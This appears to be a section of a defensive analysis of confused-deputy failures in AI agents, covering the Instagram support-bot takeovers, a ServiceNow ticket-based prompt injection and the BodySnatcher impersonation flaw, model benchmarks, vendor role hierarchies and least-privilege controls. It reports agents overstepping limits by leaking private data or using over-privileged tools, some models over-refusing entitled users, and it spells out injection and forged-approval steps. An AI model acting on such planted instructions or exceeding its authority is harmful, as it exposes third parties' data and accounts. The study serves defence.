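### What changes between a compiler and an agent

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between confused deputies in operating systems and in AI agents. First, an agent's decision depends on the wording of its input and partly on chance. Second, authority is spread across people, operators, software and services. Third, the malicious request arrives inside content such as an email or document rather than as an explicit call to the system.

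*Agents of Chaos* shows that an agent's refusal can depend on how a request is worded. Shapira and colleagues planted a Social Security number and bank details in an owner's mailbox. When a non-owner asked for the Social Security number in an email, the agent refused. When the non-owner asked for the email itself, the agent sent it without removing the number, the bank account or the medical details. Passing a test therefore shows only that an agent handled that wording on that occasion. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, would have opened the billing file whenever anyone named it, and a programmer could have found out why by reading its code.

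The failure is harder to notice when authority is spread across components. At Tymshare, one operating system had both the customer's identity and the compiler's license, so it had enough information to tell the two authorities apart. In the invoice example, the user's intentions, the email, the lost "read only" limit and the credential end up in different places, and no component has all of them when the payment is made.

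The point about embedded content is the weakest of the three because it describes only one way a request can reach the agent. In Quarkslab's first test, the patient typed the request openly, and Hardy's user also supplied a file name in the ordinary way. An agent is distinctive because it accepts almost any text in almost any field, so a designer can't list in advance where a request might appear.

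### Do models question a requester's authority?

A human clerk who received request (b) would probably ask why one customer wanted another's order, but a language model may not. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define a confused deputy failure as one in which an agent without permission asks an agent with permission to act for it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. They argue that language models are especially prone to this because they trust what they receive from upstream and are "generally not trained to question the user's authority". They list the failure among the risks of systems run by a single organization, and expect it to persist when agents from several organizations interact. They add that a business that thinks it is serving human customers may already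 be in this harder situation if some of those customers use agents.

They cite no experiment for the claim about training, but other work gives it some support. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that training data normally puts every instruction in a single "user" role. When several people talk to one model, developers usually combine their messages under that role and mark who said what in the text. Training also usually combines people's preferences into a single score. A model trained this way has no built-in representation of two users with different rights. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested older models, and all of them carried out harmful commands from another agent, including some that had refused the same commands from a person.

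Experiments by Yang and colleagues also count against the claim, at least in its general form. The researchers had 26 models guard sensitive information, such as a salary database, against simulated users. Authorized users, such as a human resources director, asked legitimate questions, while others tried to get the same information by falsely claiming authorization or playing a role. Each model received a privacy score for avoiding unauthorized disclosure and a utility score for helping authorized users, both out of 100. Seventeen models scored above 90 on privacy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9, so it almost never gave information to the wrong person.

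Some of these models protected information by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 60.4 for utility, so it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97.5 for utility but only 77.3 for privacy. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did well on both, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility. Protection tended to weaken as conversations went on, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. The benchmark tests compliance with explicit access rules. It shows that many models can apply such rules, but it gives less reason to expect them to suspect a caller when nobody has supplied a rule.

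Models also differ widely in how they treat unsupported claims. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 60 tasks that required deciding whether to take a protected action, such as a payment, based on someone's claim. Each task had a true and a false version that looked identical to the model. When the claim was false and unsigned, Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the protected action, Nemotron 3 Super chose it half the time, and Llama 4 Maverick chose it 98.3% of the time. The account by Reid and colleagues therefore fits Llama 4 Maverick well but not Claude Sonnet 5.

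Signs of authority changed the models' behavior without making it more accurate. In a separate study of 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues added an authenticated delegation to the message, and Claude's rate of acting on false claims rose by 33 to 42 percentage points, with a similar rise for true claims. In the 60-task experiment, a verified identity made Nemotron stop acting on false claims, but it also acted on far fewer true ones. Metadata unrelated to authority raised Nemotron's rate of acting to 83.3% for true and false claims alike.

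The agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes refused requests. They declined to help forge emails and to transfer their own configuration files, and one refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, though it revealed the owner's private email address in the process. According to Shapira and colleagues, the agents carried out requests from anyone as long as nothing looked outwardly harmful. So the agents gave more weight to how harmful a request sounded than to whether the person had a right to make it. That is a poor test in the supplier's case, because "What is the status of order 4418?" sounds harmless whether or not the caller owns the order.

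Reid and colleagues therefore seem right about the typical direction of the error but too general about its cause. Better training could produce a model that questions every caller, and some current models come close. But in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the true and false versions looked identical to the model, so it could not have told them apart however suspicious it was. Even a wary model that does not know which customer is calling can only refuse both (a) and (b) or answer both.

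## Three reported failures tested against the definition

### Instagram's account recovery assistant

For about six weeks in 2026, strangers could take over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to change the email address. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Meta had announced the assistant in March as a way for users to resolve account problems. One of its jobs was to help people who could not log in. Krebs on Security (2026) described the method from a video the attackers had posted. An attacker made the connection appear to come from near the owner's home, requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker set a new password.

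The attackers took over accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and posted pro-Iranian images on them. They also targeted short usernames, which sell for high prices. Whoever controlled an account could read its direct messages, contact details and date of birth, though Meta does not know what the attackers looked at. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a start date of 17 April and discovery by Meta on 31 May.

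That number is an upper limit, because some of the users it includes may have reset their own passwords. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the company counted users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose accounts a stranger had probably entered.

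Early reports disagreed about whether the attack got past two-factor authentication. SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* reported that it did. Meta's letter contradicts this, and according to Krebs on Security, the attackers admitted that their method failed on accounts that used it. The start date is less certain. Tangermann cites a report by the news site 404 Media that, judging by Telegram messages, the flaw had existed for several months, which would put its start before Meta's date.

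Commentators quickly called the breach a confused deputy. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) gave the usual reason, that the assistant apparently had permission to change accounts but no way to verify that the user was the owner. The fullest argument is in Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*. A direct API request carries the caller's identity, but a sentence in a chat does not, so other software has to attach the identity again before the tool runs. The article adds that companies used to rely on support workers' judgment for part of this check. A worker who saw a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email would have refused.

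That last claim gives support workers too much credit. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that people in these jobs can also be talked into giving away access. But a person handling thousands of such requests might have noticed the pattern.

Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". That code should have rejected the request if the caller's address didn't match the one on the account. Instead, it sent a password reset link to the address the caller gave.

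The two accounts agree that a system able to reset anyone's password did so for a stranger because nothing checked whether the stranger had any connection to the account. They differ only slightly on which component should have made the check, since Stack Overflow also thinks it belongs in ordinary code outside the model. The fact that Meta's tool worked as intended does not rule out a confused deputy, because Hardy's compiler also worked as intended and the billing file was still lost.

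Meta's account counts against the idea that somebody tricked the AI. If the letter is accurate, a plain web form connected to the same code would also have sent the link. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the case hardly qualified as prompt injection (Willison 2026).

Meta gave its recovery system the power to reset passwords so that owners could get back into their accounts. Attackers got the system to use that power for them and gained access to accounts they had no right to. This fits the working definition, which combines the access test with the purpose test. It does not fit the formal condition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, which requires an authenticated user, because the attackers had not logged in. Account recovery exists for people who can't log in, so the formal condition excludes a class of agents that need to be especially careful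 about whom they serve.

Meta's letter describes the tool's job as only sending a reset link to a user's address, but SecurityWeek and a blog quoted by Krebs on Security say the job also included attaching a new email address for people who had lost access to their old one. Comparing the new address with the old one would be useless for those users, because the two would always differ. The system would need some other proof of identity, and it apparently sometimes asked for one. According to SecurityWeek, attackers reportedly sent altered photos of the victim when the assistant requested a selfie.

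Meta's account supports the confused deputy label better than the commentators' wider description does. Mike Stay, a participant in Karp's 2025 thread, describes a confused deputy as a party led into breaking an invariant, a rule meant always to hold. In Meta's account, the invariant is that reset links go only to addresses on file. If that account is right, the system used its authority wrongly no matter who was asking. If the commentators are right, the assistant did something proper for the wrong person.

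Stack Overflow's suggested repair is hard to apply here because its sample code refuses the change unless the logged-in session belongs to the account's owner, and someone who has lost their password has no such session. Meta switched the tool off, cancelled the outstanding links and promised to compare addresses before any reset once the tool returns. That should stop this attack, but users who have lost their old mailbox will need another way to recover their accounts.

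Request (d), the refund to an unfamiliar bank account, has the same structure. According to Stack Overflow, in the week Meta disabled the support tool, it also launched a Business Agent that takes payments and closes sales for companies. The same fault in that agent could misdirect money.

### A help-desk ticket that reached an administrator's agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal work, and Now Assist is its AI product. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a demonstration by its researcher Aaron Costello in which a user with few rights, without ever talking to an agent, obtained the contents of a record they could not open.

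Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One read help-desk tickets and sorted them into categories. The other could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. The attack then went as follows:

1. The ordinary user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it.
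2. The administrator, suspecting nothing, asked the first agent to categorize the ticket.
3. The first agent followed the instructions in the description. It could not carry them out alone, so it recruited the second agent.
4. The agents read another ticket, which the ordinary user had no right to see, and copied its contents into the user's own ticket.

In other tests Costello got the agents to give a user the administrator role and found that the agents could send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. These were tests, so nobody lost any data.

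Nobody had deliberately connected the two agents. ServiceNow's software puts agents on the same channel into one team and lets them find each other by default, and Costello writes that administrators often don't realize this. He reported the behavior to ServiceNow, which told him it was intended and clarified its documentation.

The authority in this case belonged to the administrator. Unless a customer configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the session. If the ordinary user had opened a session and asked for the other ticket, the agents would have had only that user's rights, and the request should have failed. But the rule only protects against the person who starts the session. When that person is an administrator and the agent reads something written by somebody else, the writer gains the use of the administrator's privileges.

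The formal condition therefore gives the wrong answer. The administrator is the authenticated user and may read both tickets, so the requirement that the user lack permission is not met. As in the invoice example, treating the instruction's author as the user corrects the permissions but makes the authentication requirement arbitrary. The *Framework* counts logged-out users as unauthenticated, so the verdict might depend on whether the ticket's author was logged in when the administrator opened the ticket.

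Hardy's own account raises a different doubt, because his compiler misused a license of its own, while the Now Assist agents misused authority borrowed from the person running them. Hardy calls such borrowed authority the tool of Trojan horses. The demonstration resembles a Trojan horse in that respect, except that the hostile part was text rather than the program itself.

*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading hostile web pages, distinguishes the traditional problem, where it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, from an injection attack, where it is unclear what the principal intended. The Now Assist case has elements of both. The agent misread what the administrator wanted, and it also ended up working for another user, whose account and rights ServiceNow's software could have looked up.

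I don't think the difference between owned and borrowed authority matters much here, since an administrator who lends an agent rights for sorting tickets has a purpose in mind, just as Tymshare's staff did. The agents used those rights for something else, and somebody gained information they could not have obtained alone. That makes this a confused deputy if the text in the ticket counts as a request. The system did not check whether whoever wrote the first ticket had the right to see the second, or whether an agent sorting one ticket needed to open another.

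The parts supplier could have this problem even if its agent handled every caller correctly. If a manager there asked the agent to summarize the day's orders, the agent would read any instructions hidden in a comments field during the manager's session.

### An impostor with an email address

Costello found a more serious flaw in ServiceNow's products at about the same time, which he called BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). According to AppOmni's timeline, AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025 and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

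Virtual Agent is ServiceNow's chatbot, and outside programs such as Slack can pass messages to it. The system first checks which program is sending the message, and can use a secret shared between the two sides to do so. It then works out which ServiceNow user the message comes from, so that the chatbot acts with that person's rights.

ServiceNow later added connections for outside AI agents, and both checks were weak there. Every customer's system had the same secret, so anyone who learned it could send messages to all of them. The system also identified users by email address alone. A stranger with the secret and an employee's email address could therefore pose as that employee without a password or second factor.

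At first this seemed to have little use, because replies went to an address fixed in advance and the impostor could send messages but not read the answers. Costello then found that the same route could start AI agents, including ones the customer had not deployed to any channel. One agent that came with the product could create records in any database table. Posing as an administrator, Costello had it create a new user with the administrator role. He then reset that user's password and logged in.

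The agent asked for human confirmation before each change, which is a common safeguard. Costello could not see the question, but he sent an approval in the administrator's name, and the agent went ahead.

The caller was an outsider with no account, and the authority was again the administrator's. No check confirmed that the caller was the person whose address it gave. Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, notes that none of this required clever prompt injection. She also quotes ServiceNow as saying it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw.

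### Is a deceived deputy a confused one?

BodySnatcher does not meet the formal condition under either reading of "user". The person the system had on record was an administrator and had permission, and the person who actually sent the message was not authenticated.

ServiceNow did not describe BodySnatcher as a confused deputy either. It filed the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". MITRE's separate category, *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, covers products that pass on a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, so that the product itself appears to be the source. BodySnatcher fits that category poorly, because the message arrived with a false name on it and ServiceNow's software preserved that name.

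Still, there is a case for using the term more broadly. The code that linked callers to accounts could open a conversation as any user. A caller named a user, and the code supplied that user's rights, which looks a lot like the compiler using its own rights to write to a file its caller named. David Nicol goes further in Karp's thread. He imagines an assassin who gets past a hotel's guards by taking a job with a pizza company, and argues that the company is the deputy, confused into hiring him. On this view, any misplaced trust produces a confused deputy somewhere.

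A stolen password or a forged badge would then count as well, and the term would no longer identify a particular fault with a particular remedy. It is more useful to ask what would happen if the system always knew who was calling. BodySnatcher would no longer work, even with no change to the AI agent. The Now Assist attack would still work, because both the administrator and the ticket's author really were who they appeared to be. Request (b) to the parts supplier would also still work, because it comes from a genuine customer asking for someone else's order.

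BodySnatcher is therefore better classed as impersonation, because the confusion over whose authority was being used happened at the login, not in the agent. The agent did make the attack far more damaging, and ServiceNow both removed the agent and changed the secret.

The Instagram breach is harder to classify with this question, because account recovery treats the address on file as proof of identity. Only the owner should be able to open a message sent there. By skipping the comparison, the code failed both to authenticate the caller and to limit what the system did for the caller. Based on Meta's letter, I count it as a confused deputy, since sending a link to a new address was wrong for any caller. Someone who believes the wider description of the tool's job could reasonably call it impersonation instead.

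| | Instagram assistant | Now Assist | BodySnatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the request | Stranger claiming an account | Ordinary user, through a ticket | Stranger posing as an administrator |
| Authority used | Meta's power to reset passwords | The administrator's | The administrator's |
| Missing check | Whether the address was on file | Whether the ticket's author could read the other ticket | Whether the caller was the person named |
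| Harm | Up to 20,225 accounts taken over | None outside the test | None known |
| Confused deputy? | Yes, on Meta's account | Yes, judged by who wrote the instructions | No, impersonation |

### What the cases have in common

In all three failures, the attacker supplied little more than identifiers: a username and an email address on Instagram, a ticket number in Now Assist, and an administrator's email address in BodySnatcher. None of these gave the attacker any rights. The software added the rights itself, which is the separation of designation from authority that Miller and colleagues blamed for the compiler's mistake. By the time a request reached the database or the account system, it carried valid authority, so nothing would have looked wrong.

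The safeguards that depended on the conversation also did badly. ServiceNow's injection filter missed the ticket, the agent in BodySnatcher sent its confirmation question to the impostor, and attackers reportedly gave Instagram a doctored picture when it asked for a selfie. A better model might have ignored the instructions in the ticket. It would have made no difference in BodySnatcher, where the agent had good reason to obey what appeared to be an administrator, and probably little difference at Meta if the fault was in the code behind the assistant.

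People, not other companies' AI agents, carried out all three attacks, although BodySnatcher used connections that ServiceNow had built for outside agents. For the parts supplier, whose caller is a purchasing agent, the cases are evidence of how a called agent can fail, but not of what calling agents tend to ask for.

The three cases are also poor evidence of how often such failures happen. The Instagram figure is a count of accounts, all compromised through one fault in one company's system. Meta discovered the fault the same day that instructions for exploiting it spread on Telegram, after the attackers had defaced some very visible accounts. Quieter attackers might have continued for longer, and a similar fault at a smaller company might never have reached the news.

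The ServiceNow cases are demonstrations, and Costello chose the setup for the first one. AppOmni sells a product that watches for such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but ServiceNow confirmed the behavior in one case and fixed the flaw in the other. AppOmni reports that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected applications. That suggests the flaw could have affected many large companies, but AppOmni does not say how many of these customers had the vulnerable connections active.

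The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of BodySnatcher, but it made that entry two days after the vulnerability record was published. An attacker's actions would also have appeared in a customer's logs under the administrator's name, so the customer could easily have missed them. Estimating how common such failures are would require knowing how many agents accept requests from outsiders while holding privileges those outsiders lack, and testing a fair sample of them.

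## How the caller's role affects what the agent does for it

The supplier might try to fix its problem by deciding how much weight its agent gives the purchasing agent's words. Model developers already train models to rank the parties to a conversation, and a party's place in this ranking is its role. A business's standing instructions outweigh a customer's message, which outweighs text on a web page.

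### Roles in Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude has three kinds of principal. Anthropic trains the model. Operators build products on Claude and usually instruct it through a system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation. Users write in the conversation itself. Claude generally trusts Anthropic most, then operators, then users, although users have some entitlements that operators can't remove.

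A party's role depends on its place in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is. An Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt is an operator, and software that writes in the user turn is a user. So the supplier's caller can be a user even though it is an AI agent.

A caller can also be a non-principal. Askell and colleagues give the example of Claude negotiating for one person against an AI agent that represents another. Claude should be courteous to the other agent if that agent is courteous too, but it doesn't have to follow the agent's instructions and may treat it with suspicion if it shows ill intent. Documents, search results and tool outputs are also non-principal inputs, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note them and decide what to do based on what its principals want.

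The purchasing agent fits both descriptions. Like a user, it writes where a customer would write, but like the agent in the example, it negotiates for someone else when it haggles over a quote. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that roles are sometimes ambiguous or clear only from context, and expect to publish more guidance on settings with several agents. Meanwhile, the supplier would do well to state the caller's role in its system prompt.

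Operators can also raise or lower the trust that users get. They can tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupation, or give users up to the same trust as the operator. Without such permission, Claude should be wary of text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator, and should normally give it only as much weight as the user's own words. Claude can still follow such text when it asks for more caution, because it would do the same for any user. For example, if a customer claims to be the supplier's accounts department, the agent should give that claim no weight in deciding whether to approve a refund, but it can comply if the same customer asks it to hold the refund back.

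### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI (2025) divides authority more finely in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The version of October 2025 has these levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary between products.
3. Developer: instructions from the business that builds on the model, which is the operator here.
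4. User: instructions from the people or programs that use the product.
5. Guideline: defaults that the context alone can override.
6. No authority: tool results, quoted text, files and the model's own earlier messages.

The model should collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake. It should follow the rest. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells a car dealer's sales agent to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1. The agent should refuse because the sale conflicts with what the dealer implicitly wants.

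OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organized around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier text and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's own description, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

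In the October 2025 version, the model should ignore instructions in text that has no authority of its own, unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to that text. The supplier could therefore pass the caller's messages to its agent as quoted data and tell the agent which kinds of request in them to act on.

The supplier's own code sets which of these levels the caller gets. Each message to an OpenAI model has a role label, which the application sets and the model cannot change. OpenAI describes the "user" label as being for input from end users and as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. In Ghumare's sample code for A2A, the calling program's message already has the role "user". A developer who carries that label over to the model gives every caller the user level, perhaps without thinking about it.

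### The four requests under three roles

Suppose the supplier's short system prompt asks the agent to help customers with order status and quotes, and to handle refunds of up to $5,000. The table shows roughly what the agent should do with each request under the two developers' rules. The last column shows what the service account allows.

| Request | Caller as operator | Caller as user | Caller as non-principal | Service account |
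|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Status of its own order | Answer | Answer | Answer, since the supplier wants customers served | Allows |
| (b) Status of another customer's order | Answer | Refuse, if the agent notices whose order it is | Refuse, if the agent notices whose order it is | Allows |
| (c) Quote based on confidential costs | Give the quote, and the costs if asked | Give the quote | Give the quote | Allows |
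| (d) Refund to an unfamiliar account | Pay | Ask about the account first | Treat the new account as an unproven claim | Allows |

A supplier could accidentally give a customer the operator's level of trust. Someone might tell the agent to trust verified partners as much as the supplier, or write code that pastes the caller's message into the system prompt. Anthropic's ceiling on trust wouldn't help, because it still lets users get as much trust as the operator, whose credential the agent holds. The caller could then ask for anything a manager at the supplier could, including the orders of the other 199 customers. The agent would probably comply, because Askell and colleagues want Claude to give operators the benefit of the doubt when an instruction could plausibly have a legitimate business reason.

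If the caller is a user, the agent has reasons to refuse (b), but they differ between the two developers. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties, including the other customer. OpenAI's models have less freedom to act on such a concern. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, and the October 2025 version of the spec forbids them to act on their own as enforcers of laws or morality. Their refusal must therefore be based on the chain of command. The supplier never wrote a rule about other customers' orders, so the agent would have to infer one, as the car dealer's agent did. Mowshowitz reports that the newest version puts more emphasis on root rules preventing the exposure of private personal information. This might protect a patient's history, but it probably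 doesn't cover the delivery date of a crate of bearings.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in the new Model Spec that is close to (d), in which an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if the bank details have changed. This works if the agent asks someone who knows the right details and isn't the source of the suspicious ones. The supplier's agent would naturally ask the party it is talking to, but if an attacker has taken over the purchasing agent, the attacker will confirm the new account, much as Costello approved his own changes in BodySnatcher. The supplier's agent needs to ask the supplier's staff or a contact the supplier already has on file.

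The caller might also tell the agent not to ask for confirmation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. He reports an AI model's assessment that this changes little in practice, given what users could already do. But the supplier shouldn't rely on the default. A rule that the agent must confirm new bank accounts with staff has more force in the system prompt, since a user's instructions can't override a developer's.

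If the caller is a non-principal, the agent no longer has to obey it, but the agent still follows the supplier, which told it to serve customers. It therefore still answers (a) and prepares the quote in (c). The main benefit is that the caller's insistence, urgency and claims of seniority should count for less. That could have helped the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, one of which gave its owner's emails to a researcher who invented a deadline. Making the caller a non-principal doesn't reduce what the agent can read or pay.

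### A role is not a permission

The last column of the table is the same in every row, and it would be the same for any role. A role determines whose instructions the model should follow. When the supplier changes the caller's label, the service account's permissions, which determine the resources it may use, stay the same. The role can therefore affect only whether the model asks for the action.

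A caller's role doesn't contain enough information to replace permissions, which link a particular party to a particular resource. Suppose a supplier has 200 customers with 50 orders each. That makes 10,000 orders and 200 × 10,000 = 2,000,000 possible pairs of customer and order. The order belongs to the customer in only 10,000 of these pairs, or one in 200, but the caller's role is "user" in all of them. A rule that looks only at the role must allow every pair or refuse every pair. It can't distinguish a customer asking for its own order from one asking for another customer's, so the agent can identify the caller's role correctly and still give the caller someone else's order.

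A party with more authority to instruct the agent can have less right to see some data. A contractor who writes the supplier's system prompt gives the agent some of its most authoritative instructions, but may have no right to see the supplier's cost prices. A customer negotiating against the agent is a non-principal, but is entitled to see its own invoices.

Ranking instructions also helps only when they conflict. The supplier asked its agent to answer questions about orders, and the caller in (b) asks a question about an order, so the two instructions, read literally, agree. The supplier's instruction can take priority only if the supplier has written, or the model infers, a further instruction that customers may see only their own orders. In (c) there isn't even an implied conflict, because the supplier wants the agent to give quotes.

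The supplier could use finer roles, such as "customer 88" instead of "user", much as ordinary business software gives accountants and warehouse staff different access. The finer role is useful only if something looks up which orders belong to customer 88 and refuses access to the rest, which is a permission check. If ordinary code does that check, protecting the order no longer depends on how the model ranks instructions.

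Roles can also change when one agent hands work to another. Under Anthropic's rules, a Claude model that directs other Claude models acts as their operator or user. If the supplier's agent passes refunds to a finance subagent, the caller's request in (d), including the stranger's bank account number, reaches the subagent as an instruction from its own principal. The customer's text now has the authority of the supplier's agent, although no one decided to trust it more. Text that subagents return doesn't gain authority this way, because the rules call for the directing model to treat it as information rather than instructions.

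OpenAI has rules against this kind of drift. In the October 2025 version, a model that delegates must ensure that its subagents, and any third parties, work within the same limits. The new version adds, as Mowshowitz notes, that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation. Both rules depend on the delegating agent. The subagent sees only the instruction it receives and can't tell whether somebody dropped a limit along the way, which is how the finance agent in the invoice example came to make a payment. The first rule is even harder to follow between companies. A2A hides the called agent's tools from the caller, so the customer's purchasing agent has no way to ensure that the supplier's agent stays within any limits.

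### Can a model that knows the caller's role refuse?

A defender of roles can reply that the supplier has written a poor system prompt. Suppose the supplier adds that the caller is customer 88 and that the agent may discuss only customer 88's orders. This instruction has the operator's authority, so request (b) now conflicts with it, and the agent should refuse under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. If the agent obeys, the contractor, the finance subagent and the two million pairs don't matter much.

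This reply is right about what an obedient model would do with (b), provided the model knows who is calling and whose order is being requested. The caller's identity must come from the login system, because the caller can write anything in its message. The request contains only an order number, such as 4418, and with the lookup tool as the supplier built it, the agent can find out who owns the order only by reading it. By the time the agent could refuse, it has already used the service account to read a record that the caller is not allowed to see. Refusing keeps the agent from passing on the contents, but they remain in the conversation, where the caller can try again to get them out with a later message.

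Quarkslab's medical assistant is a small test of the reply. The assistant was instructed to use only the logged-in patient's records. It refused a direct request to break that rule but followed a hidden note on a web page that did the same. Under either developer's rules, the note had no authority and the assistant should have followed its instruction. But the test used a 2024 model, and newer models follow access rules much better. Most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested scored above 90 out of 100 for privacy, and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to 100.

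A score in the high nineties is good enough for many purposes, but it is less reassuring when a caller can keep trying. If the supplier's agent wrongly answers one in 100 improper requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% after 69 attempts and 87% after 200. A purchasing agent could send 200 messages in an afternoon. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one wording may refuse it every time. But *Agents of Chaos* found that a change of wording could turn a refusal into a full disclosure, and a caller who finds a wording that works can use it for all the other customers' orders.

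In tests by Yang and colleagues, some models' privacy scores also fell over longer conversations, which is a problem for an agent that deals with the same customer all day. But a supplier can't just choose the most cautious model. GPT-5.6 Sol often failed people who were entitled to an answer. If a supplier's agent refuses to discuss customers' own orders, they will phone the supplier instead, and the supplier will gain little from the agent. Askell and colleagues similarly write that unhelpfulness from Claude is never "trivially 'safe'".

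Telling the model more about the caller may not improve its judgment either. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, signs of authority changed how often the models acted but did little to help them tell true claims from false ones. If the supplier adds "this is a verified customer" to the system prompt, the agent might become more willing to pay the refund in (d), even though the doubt about that request was never about the customer's identity.

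The developers don't guarantee that their models will follow these rankings. OpenAI stated in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick quotes the same words in its report on the October 2026 version. Askell and colleagues write that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution. A business that builds on either company's models therefore can't rely on them to behave as described every time.

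Cases (c) and (d) would remain problems even if the model followed every instruction in the right order of priority. In (c), it would give the quote because the supplier asked for quotes, even if the quote revealed a cost price. In (d), it could see that the account is unfamiliar, but not whether it belongs to the customer. The supplier can instruct the model to stop and ask, but this helps only as long as the model follows that instruction when a caller argues against it.

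### Planning for the model to fail

In the parts supplier's case, a caller that talked the agent out of its instructions could get every order, every cost price and refunds of up to $5,000 each. The caller's role affects how hard these things are to get, but not what a successful caller could take.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules in Claude, but they think clear rules make the most sense when errors would do great harm, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to exploit it. At least the last two conditions apply to sending $4,000 to a stranger's account. They also note that rules make a model harder to manipulate. They are writing about rules inside the model, but the argument is stronger for a rule that ordinary code enforces, because callers can't talk the model out of it.

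OpenAI's October 2025 version already requires an agent that works on its own to have an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets out what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI compares this to least privilege and to capability-based security, which grew from work like Hardy's. It also recommends recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and constraints on each tool, so that the platform can validate and enforce it. Every scope also needs a timer, and when it expires the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

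For the supplier, such a record might allow refunds only to bank accounts on file. If a caller persuaded the agent that the new account was genuine and the agent requested the payment, the supplier's code would refuse it without needing to recognize the manipulation. However, OpenAI's example record has no field for who is calling, so it treats (a) and (b) the same way unless the supplier adds the caller's identity to the constraints on the lookup tool.

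## Limiting the authority the agent holds

A rule that refunds may go only to bank accounts on file applies to every caller, so the supplier can set it before solving the harder problem of knowing who is calling. Such limits follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the authority its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The same paper describes complete mediation, which means checking every access when it happens instead of relying on one check at the start.

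In May 2026, six government agencies in five countries gave similar advice in joint guidance on AI agents, announced by CISA (2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies warn that a single compromise is worse when an agent has too many privileges. The supplier can reduce its agent's privileges by restricting its tools, the credentials those tools use, the values a call may contain, and how long each permission lasts.

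### Which tools the agent has

The coarsest way to limit an agent's authority is to decide in advance which tools it can use. This is called tool gating, or capability gating in some papers. If the supplier's agent has no tool for changing prices, no caller can persuade it to change one.

Leaving a powerful tool on the list and trusting the model to use it sparingly works less well than removing it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, with six tools for each task. All six could do the job, but three had far more authority than it needed. In a task to change an employee's manager, the ordinary tools went through the normal personnel process, while the powerful ones bypassed it, for example by writing straight to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. Six of the eleven models used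 a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before they had tried all the ordinary ones. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, but it was also more likely to do so after errors. It chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, and after two ordinary tools had failed in 35.

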